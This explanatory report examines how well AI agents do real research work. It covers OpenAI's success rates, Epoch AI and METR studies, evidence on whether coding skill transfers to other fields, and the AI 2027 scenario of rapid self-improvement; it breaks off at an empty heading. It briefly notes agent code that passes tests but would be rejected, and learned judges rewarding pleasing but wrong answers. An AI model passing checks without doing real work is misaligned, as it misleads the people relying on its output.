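OpenAI has published the most detailed record of agents doing real work. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the preceding six months, though, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

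OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, estimated how often agents succeed without such help. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success varied even more by type of work. Some of the categories below come from TechRadar, and two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT. The categories may overlap, because some are broad areas and others are single kinds of task.

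| Type of work at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The lowest figure is for writing code, which is surprising for a coding agent. Writing a new program that passes its tests is different from making a change that has to fit a huge private system and run quickly for millions of users. Agents did best at monitoring or explaining things.

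Part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI warns. In January they mostly had agents write research and infrastructure code. By August all kinds of use had grown, with large increases in technical help and monitoring, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. Monitoring is easy for agents, so more of it raises the average even if the model hasn't improved. But researchers who trust a new model may give it harder problems, which lowers the average. It's unclear from OpenAI's data which effect was larger.

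The success rates may also overstate how well the agents perform. For the September report, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. TechRadar reports that researchers have found serious mistakes in work that looked finished.

OpenAI's researchers still use agents heavily. In October the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. Agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's people and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The trades were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents. But they also see the agents fail every day, so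 their answers are good evidence that an agent can be very useful while failing more than half the time on longer tasks.

When OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from, they credited people with nearly all of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to a person, with models helping to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was human but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in charge of later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for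 both models. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

### Naam's comparison

In November, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared these data with the charts that many forecasts rely on. He calculates that on real tasks inside the companies, agents reach 80% success only on jobs of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which has published a similar chart. Benchmark scores would suggest roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or the scenario *AI 2027* would predict.

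He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for failures that aren't the model's fault, such as when researchers give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks or the agents' tools break. This adjustment favours AI, which works against his own argument. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, though, so the difference between 16 minutes and nine is a poor guide to which company has better agents.

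The last two rows of this table are a rough check, made by fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates. Each range of task lengths is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| OpenAI's agents, without help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
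| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The unadjusted calculation gives 16 minutes for October, so Naam's figure is about right. It also supports him on the trend in the 80% horizon, which barely changed in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's current figure of 3.6 months but faster than the seven months that made the chart famous.

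The 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the data because it is far shorter than the tasks used to calculate it. If October's success on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only a few minutes. Any multiple based on the 80% horizon, including 33, could therefore be off by a factor of two. The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also an estimate, since it uses the five-point rule to convert index scores into hours.

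The 50% figures are firmer, and the gap between them is smaller than at 80%. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. METR's times come from people new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows it, that could explain the whole difference, because METR found that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long. This is plausible but unproven, since OpenAI describes its lengths only as the estimated time a human would take. Naam allows for a gap of up to tenfold from this cause but argues that the gap at 80% is too big for it. Messy instructions and unfamiliar systems probably explain much of the rest, since they can make an AI fail even a short task.

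### Epoch AI's test on its own work

OpenAI measured whether tasks succeeded, while Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, assessed the quality of the results. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's own capabilities index. Two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. That is a serious handicap for an agent working alone, because it will stop at a draft that still needs improvement.

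A standard as high as Epoch AI's can hide progress. A model that improved from 40% to 80% of the employee standard would still fall short on every task. The results are good evidence that unaided agents can't yet replace Epoch AI's researchers, but one round of testing can't show how fast agents are getting closer to doing so.

METR has another measure, the "expenditure horizon", that records partial progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget up to which an AI gets more improvement for its money than people do. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models each worked alone with up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gains, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300,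 so the agents could compete with people on small budgets, but people got better value from larger ones.

### Level and trend

The benchmarks clearly overstate how much an agent can do alone in a real workplace. Reading 27 hours as "three days of an employee's work" overstates it by a factor of about ten at 50% success, and by more at 80%. The sceptic's reply to the second premise is well supported on this point.

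The premise, however, is about growth, and real-world success has grown quickly. In seven months, OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled it on longer ones. Changes in the mix of tasks may explain part of that, but newer models also do better when the task stays the same. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to speed up the same training program with one of two models. The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the group with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. People steered the work in both groups, so the pilot measures the improvement in the models but doesn't show how much either could do alone.

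On the rough OpenAI figures, a 50% horizon that starts at 2 hours 13 minutes and doubles every five months would reach a working month in about 31 months, around May 2029. METR's trend reaches it in the second half of 2027. By this estimate, the messiness of real work delays the milestone by less than two years.

At 80% success, the same method gives about 14 years. That figure rests on a change from 13 minutes to 16, so it is hardly a forecast, but it does show that the disagreement is about reliability. In METR's 2025 data, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same rate. If that holds in real work, reliability will trail raw ability by no more than a year or two. In OpenAI's figures, reliability seems to have been lagging. People can make good use of an agent that succeeds half the time if its mistakes are easy to spot, as with a failed test. But they will have to keep checking any work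 where a mistake would go unnoticed until a supplier complained, however long the tasks that the agent can sometimes finish.

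## Whether skill at coding carries over to other kinds of thinking

METR measures its time horizons mostly on software tasks, and OpenAI's records cover the work of AI researchers. An agent that could do a month of programming unaided might still be unable to review a contract or run a hospital ward. The argument would then fail at its third premise, that ability will reach beyond code. The argument gives two ways this could happen, and the first is that skill at one kind of task transfers to another.

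### Three causes of the same improvement

Suppose a company releases a model that is better at code than its predecessor and also finds more errors in contracts. Practice at code may have taught it to check every requirement, which would be transfer. But the company may also have trained it on contracts, or started from a better base model (the network after pretraining) that had learned more about everything. A customer would see the same improvement whichever explanation was correct.

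A controlled experiment can settle the matter, but comparing released models can't, because companies change all of these things at once and publish little about their training. In the experiment, researchers train a copy of a base model on code alone and give both versions the contract test. A second copy, trained on contracts, shows how much direct practice would have achieved. A third copy, trained on something unrelated, is also useful because a raw base model may give its answers in a form that can't be scored, and almost any training might fix that.

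An AI can become good at many kinds of work without skill at one carrying over to another, if it is trained on each. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied one reinforcement learning recipe to the small open model gpt-oss-20b in three separate runs, changing only the task specification. The model's success rate rose from about 11% to 43% at fixing bugs, from 22% to 52% at researching hard questions on the web, and from 48% to 55% at using everyday applications such as online shops. If a company put all three kinds of training into one product, the product would look like a coding agent that had become a general one, even if no skill had carried over between fields.

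### Training on mathematics, with and without code

Many of the controlled experiments train models on mathematics, where a program can grade a response just by comparing its final answer with the correct one. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. Its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its score on IFEval, which tests how exactly a model follows instructions, barely changed.

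The training method mattered a great deal. When Huan and colleagues trained the same base model to imitate worked solutions to the same problems, its IFEval score fell from 69% to about 42%. They also tested more than 20 existing models trained for reasoning, and for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other areas.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of the same base model on 48,000 of the same team's mathematics problems, and a second copy on those problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Comparing the two gives an idea of what training on code adds.

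| Test (scores in %) | Before training | Mathematics only | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 |
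| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 |

Code made up only about a tenth of the second copy's problems, and both copies trained for the same number of steps. The second copy still did better than the copy trained without code on 12 of the 15 tests outside programming. The biggest difference, 13 points, was in contest mathematics. This is fairly direct evidence that practising code can improve other kinds of thinking, but it rests on one training run of each kind, and the contest has just 30 problems.

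The losses matter as much for the argument, because both copies became worse than the original at using tools and following instructions, which an office agent must do constantly. The pattern did not hold for a different base model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics, its tool use improved from 43.3% to 52.6%, but its planning got worse.

A large gain can also reflect a starting score that was measured too low. Huan and colleagues recorded a rise on the planning test from 10.7% to 65.4%, but Cheng and colleagues gave the same test to the same base model and got 54.3% before any training. Most of the 55-point gain therefore probably came from how Huan's team ran the test, for instance from answers that its scoring software couldn't read.

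*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the control with unrelated training. The researchers trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy trained on mathematics, and its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although its training contained almost no programming. Another copy reached 82.3% after training on open-ended conversation, which has no correct answers, so a separate reward model that had learned from people's preferences scored its replies.

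If practice at chatting improves a model's programming as much as practice at mathematics does, mathematics is not especially useful for teaching programming. More likely, the base model could already write much better programs than it usually did, and either kind of practice brought out that ability. Yin and colleagues did find real improvement in reasoning. On one mathematics test, badly formatted answers were rare from the start, and nearly all the gain came from fewer mistakes in the working.

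Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares replies to open-ended requests, the model's win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9% after practice at mathematics, and to 61.2% after practice at conversation instead. Practice at checkable problems improved the model's conversation less than half as much as practice at conversation did.

### Experiments that start from code

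Fewer experiments have trained models on code alone, and their results conflict. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training models to reason about what programs do raised their average mathematics scores by up to 5.33 percentage points. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), code training had contrasting effects on a base model and a version already trained to follow instructions. The base model picked up a rigid style that spoiled the format of its answers on other kinds of tasks.

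Training a model on mathematics seems to improve its coding, and vice versa. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found gains in both directions, but neither kind of training improved performance on questions that depend on knowledge, which the paper attributed to the different patterns of reasoning involved. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), however, found that training on mathematics brought only marginal gains in programming and science. Larger models also got worse at logic puzzles, so a bigger model doesn't automatically transfer more of what it learns.

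Coding skill can fail to carry over even from one programming language to another. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in one language did little to improve performance in another and sometimes worsened it. A person who learns to write better programs in Python would expect to keep most of that skill when switching to Go.

At the optimistic end, *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that training on games improved algebra by 21.8% and a group of cognition tasks by 13.1%, even though the model learned little about the games themselves. This suggests that transfer isn't peculiar to mathematics and code. But these particular gains would have been hard to predict from the subject of the training, so transfer is a poor basis for planning.

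### Why the same training helps one task and hurts another

Cheng and colleagues offer a mechanism that accounts for both gains and losses. They treat an answer as having two stages. The model first selects a strategy, such as simplifying a problem algebraically or searching through every case, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that earned reward more likely. The preference then spreads to other tasks, depending on how much their representation inside the network overlaps with that of the training problems. With two strategies and a single training problem, their formula reduces to

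new odds = old odds × mᶜ

Here m is the factor by which training multiplied the odds of the favoured strategy on the training problem, and c is the overlap between that problem and the new task, which determines how much of the preference carries over. If m is 4 and c is 0.5, the odds double, so a model that chose the strategy half the time on the new task will now choose it two-thirds of the time. Whether this helps depends on the task. Assuming the model carries out either strategy perfectly, its success rises from 50% to 67% if the new task calls for the favoured strategy and falls to 33% if it calls for the other one.

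To test whether strategies shift with training, the team compared 16 answers from the original model with 16 from the trained model on each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers, though some of these strategies might have appeared in a larger sample.

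On the 2024 mathematics contest, the maths-trained model solved 33% of problems at the first try, against 16% for the original model. With 1,024 tries at each problem, the original solved 90% and the trained model 83%. Training had made the model more reliable, but it could no longer solve a few problems that the original could solve through luck or varied attempts. On a harder task called BoxNet, the trained model did better with both one try and 1,024, so training doesn't always narrow what a model can do.

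*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained with reinforcement learning in other fields, but improved at logic, simulation and work with tables mainly when trained on those tasks. The paper attributes the difference to pretraining, which had covered the first group well and the second badly. Reinforcement learning in many different fields can bring out knowledge a model already has, but not knowledge that pretraining never supplied.

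*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared the directions in which training on different fields pushed a model's weights, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Code and mathematics each conflicted with almost every other field, and most of all with each other, but the conflict was mild, with nearly all the values within 0.15 of zero. The paper interprets this as a sign that the base models had already learned mathematics and code so thoroughly that more training only sharpened a specialised skill. If so, today's models may have little left to gain in other fields from more training on code.

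### Habits of work

Those experiments mostly used short questions. An agent on a long job also needs to keep track of the instructions, notice when something has gone wrong and check the result before it stops. These habits could carry over to other fields even where knowledge doesn't.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a large open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding and command-line tasks. Its scores rose on all six benchmarks they tried, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On one benchmark, the original model's typical failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. One task listed 20 requirements, and the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model met all 20 requirements.

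Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" and not new knowledge of the subject. Somebody reviewing a contract needs the same habit. The study shows that the habit carries over to new projects and harnesses, but all six benchmarks consist of coding and command-line work, so they don't test whether it would carry over to other professions. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and have an interest in showing that a small set of expert tasks can improve a model a lot.

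Skill may also carry over in the other direction, from office work to coding. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained another open model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 363 office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and calendars, none involving programming. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult set of real software problems, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and its changes added about a quarter as many lines of code as before.

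The same habits improved in office tasks. When asked how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a store, the original model divided clicks by visits. This gave rates above 100%, which the model flagged as strange but did not correct. The trained model worked out what the columns meant and divided visits by clicks.

This is the best evidence that office work and programming draw on a common skill, though it comes from one run on one model. The training began with 3,000 successful runs on office tasks by a different model, Kimi K2.6, so imitation may explain part of the gain. The study also didn't compare the gain with that from the same amount of training on software. Transfer from office work to code doesn't guarantee transfer from code to office work, as Yin and colleagues' lopsided results show.

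A smaller experiment suggests that learning to use code can help with other subjects. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to solve mathematics problems by running code. The model then did better on questions in physics, biology, business and philosophy, while using tools more and giving shorter answers. The likely cause is again a habit, in this case knowing when to stop reasoning in words and calculate.

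### Progress in different fields

Experiments on small open models may not predict what the largest companies' models do, so comparing progress across fields is also useful. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. On software, contest mathematics and science questions, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing about as fast, with a lag of about two years. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

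Those levels are now out of date. If computer use stayed two years behind software, its horizon would now be very roughly an hour, about where software's was in early 2025. METR still reports, in a more recent account of its method, that other fields show similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Transfer would produce similar growth rates in different fields, but so would better base models or companies training on every field at once. METR's comparison can't separate these causes. Its sample also leans towards fields where AI does well, because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score. The benchmarks barely test the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid jobs in the United States.

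Epoch AI's April 2026 study of whether progress has accelerated comes closer to separating the causes. Progress sped up on three measures when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on that set-up.

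WeirdML is a coding test, so if practice at code built a general skill, the benefit should have appeared there before it appeared in law or medicine. A sceptic can fairly take the lack of a visible benefit as a sign that companies get what they train for. The evidence is weak, though, because Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change in the pace of improvement.

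### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can accept the second premise, that time horizons are growing, and still expect agents to remain specialists, because models learn what a program can easily check. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in mathematics and code, where a program can supply the reward, but that open-ended writing has no such check and models tend to produce fluent, low-quality text.

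That describes well where the method works best, but it overstates the limit. Pretraining needs no check beyond the next token, and Yin and colleagues' conversational model improved with a learned judge instead of a right answer. Training on code may even improve learned judges. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on code that outscored an established rival at judging both chat (83.0 to 80.6) and mathematics (79.9 to 75.0). A learned judge can still reward a pleasing but wrong answer.

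The sceptic then says that most important judgements can't be checked easily. It may take a year to learn whether a manager hired the right person, and even then the outcome depends on much else. Biological questions have definite answers, but finding them takes experiments. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) gave this as the reason AI's major gains had come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics. If a laboratory test takes a week, a developer gets about 50 rounds of feedback a year, while a coding agent can get 50 in an afternoon. This part of the argument is hard to dispute because it depends on how the world works rather than on what the models can do.

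The sceptic's next claim is that models generalise worse than people. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". CTech reports his view that a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything, and that the field needs a new principle of learning. The failure to carry skill from one programming language to another supports him. A developer can partly make up for poor generalisation by training a model in far more fields than any person could practise. But this works best where results are easy to check, so it helps least with the kind of judgement the sceptic has in mind.

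Finally, people learn on the job. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes Sutskever as saying in the interview that a human being lacks a huge amount of knowledge and that "we rely on continual learning". His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had given this as the main reason for his own doubts in an essay that June. Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt and have only written notes on what the last student did wrong.

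Such learning can make a large difference. The agents METR tested on its own software performed like outside contractors, who were far slower than the staff. A contractor who stays for a year comes to know the work as the staff do, but an agent whose weights don't change has to rely on notes, past files and whatever fits in its prompt. Notes can record that a supplier always invoices late, but they are a poor way to pass on a sense of which irregularities matter. Developers can also train the next model on the last one's mistakes. This is a kind of learning, but it happens in the developer's data centre, not while the agent is working for the customer.

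Sutskever does not conclude that AI will stay narrow. He imagines a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn a job. His argument gives a reason to doubt that present methods will produce such a learner, but it would no longer apply if someone found a method that did.

### Proteins and physics

General-purpose models can already do work outside software. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) described models that design new proteins through reasoning and code.

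Earlier work of this kind relied on a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, which OpenAI trained on proteins and information about their evolution and function. The newer models are the same ones that write code and answer ordinary questions.

Theoretical physics is another test of breadth, and *TheoPhysEval* (2026) assesses how well AI agents solve physics problems on their own. But a calculation with one right answer is almost as easy to check as a program, so it suits reinforcement learning, as do the mathematical proofs that AI now produces.

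Models that design proteins are clearly good at more than code, but this doesn't show that their skill at coding carried over to biology, because OpenAI may have trained them on biology directly. Showing what the coding contributed would require comparing them with otherwise identical models that had not practised coding.

Protein design is harder for the sceptic to explain than physics, because checking a design takes a laboratory. OpenAI said of its earlier protein model that computer-based tests are often of limited value, since a better score may not mean a more useful protein. Even so, an experiment can settle whether a protein binds. Much of the work is also done with software. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an earlier general-purpose model excelled at carrying out protein-design workflows and at reproducing published biological AI tools. An agent that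 does this is using its coding skill directly, so it can work in biology without any deeper change in its thinking.

Both fields therefore fit a revised version of the sceptic's view, in which AI's skill is limited to work that somebody can check, rather than to code. Such work includes much more than code, and its range grows whenever someone finds an easier way to check results. The revised view would be wrong if models became good at work outside that range. Models did badly on such work in METR's recent tests, but they were improving. AI's success in forecasting contests also counts against a strict version of the view, since the answers to those questions arrive only after weeks or months.

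It matters for safety whether a model's abilities come from separate training in each field or from transfer between fields. With separate training, the developer knows which fields it has covered and can test those before release. Transfer can produce ability in fields nobody thought to test, as when training on mathematics made Yin and colleagues' model much better at programming.

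## Whether AI that writes code can speed up the making of better AI

Coding agents could speed up the development of better medical AI even if practice at code taught a model nothing about medicine. Patel (2026) makes this argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, while conceding that today's models are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace his video editor. It is still far better than GPT-3 at nearly every task. Patel expects AI that excels at one narrow job, machine learning research, to build successors that are good at the rest.

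The modest version of this argument is that agents make AI research a few times faster. In the dramatic version, each improved AI speeds up research again, causing an intelligence explosion, in which each gain comes sooner than the last.

### From coder to superintelligence in nine months

*AI 2027* is the best-known account of a dramatic speed-up. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company builds agents that take over its coding and then its research, and the last milestones follow within months.

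| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Speed of AI research (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding of the company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the intellectual work of the best researcher | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far better research than the best person's | November 2027 | 250 |
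| Superintelligence | Far better thinking than the best person's in nearly every field | December 2027 | 2,000 |

To get these dates, the authors estimated how long each step would take if people did the research, then divided by the speed in the last column. They estimated that going from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take people about four years. With research going 5 to 25 times as fast, it takes about five months. The next step would take people 19 years but takes three months, and the last would take them 95 years but takes one or two months. If the human estimates are right but the speeds are halved, the same steps take a year and a half.

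In December 2025 the authors released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. METR's *Notes* describe a simplified version that Thomas Kwa built in February 2026, which predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

By November 2026, there was evidence against the assumption that had pushed the scenario's dates back. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that the scenario has AI research reaching double speed in early 2027, while METR found roughly that speed at Anthropic in October 2026. If METR is right, the world is a few months ahead of the original scenario on this measure, and that assumption looks too cautious.

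### When a loop speeds up and when it slows down

Doubling the speed of research once doesn't create an explosion. Each improvement also has to produce the next one faster, although the easiest ideas have already gone. Economists describe this contest with a simple model of how knowledge grows:

growth rate of S = k · E^λ · S^(−β)

Here S is the level of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of one chip. The growth rate is the percentage by which S rises in a year, E is research effort, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes growth only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. After S doubles, the same research effort produces 71% of the previous growth rate if β is 0.5, and 54% if β is 0.9.

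When people supply the effort, growth slows unless companies keep hiring. If AI supplies all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. Replacing E with S in the formula gives S^(λ−β), so each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

| With λ = 0.6 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.93 | 1.23 |
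| First doubling (assumed) | 1 year | 1 year |
| Tenth doubling | 6 months | 6.5 years |
| All ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain | 7.5 years | 30 years |

AI does all the research in both columns, yet progress speeds up in one and slows down in the other, so full automation is not enough for an explosion. Progress can also accelerate gradually. If each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take more than seven years if the first takes a year, but only 15 months if the first takes two months. The timetable in *AI 2027* requires a fast start as well as a favourable exponent.

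The calculation also assumes that nothing is left for people to do. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents do 80 days' worth of it ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of only about 3.6 times. If the agents did their share instantly, the speed-up would still be only fivefold. The project could reach the superhuman researcher's 25-fold speed only if no more than 4% of the original working time stayed at the old pace, including time spent waiting for experiments.

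### What agents already do in AI research

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged by May. The company concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

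Kwa (2026) argues that the code figures still imply a large gain. If each line is as good and as concise as before, a researcher's output more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate depends on the assumption about quality. METR reported in another note, from March, that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on quality, though many think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

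Agents are also good at improving a result when someone else has chosen the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

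In a more open-ended project, Anthropic studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Ideas in AI research often work only on small models, and finding this out requires a larger, more expensive experiment.

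Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestion from Claude's best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases and the one from Mythos Preview in 64%. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when they had gone wrong. It is more useful for comparing the models, and suggests that the newer one had better judgement on small decisions. The test did not cover larger decisions, such as choosing a month's research programme, and OpenAI's researchers still credit people with nearly all the main ideas behind their recent models.

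### Why researchers' own estimates are weak evidence

People who use AI coding tools every day may misjudge how much faster the tools make them. In a randomised trial published in July 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

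In its February 2026 progress report, METR said that newer AI probably speeds developers up rather than slowing them down, but that its method no longer gave reliable results. Some developers would not take part without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The trial was therefore losing the cases where AI was likely to help most, which biases the estimate of the speedup downwards. METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, to get developers to comply. The errors in developers' estimates in the earlier trial remain relevant, because they had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

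In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, the figure in informal Slack polls was about 12 times for its best unreleased model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards those answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a shared computer.

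Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users, the median reported gain in speed was threefold, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic's report had also wrongly counted a missing answer as a "no", which made the models look less capable of replacing researchers.

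### METR's assessment of Anthropic

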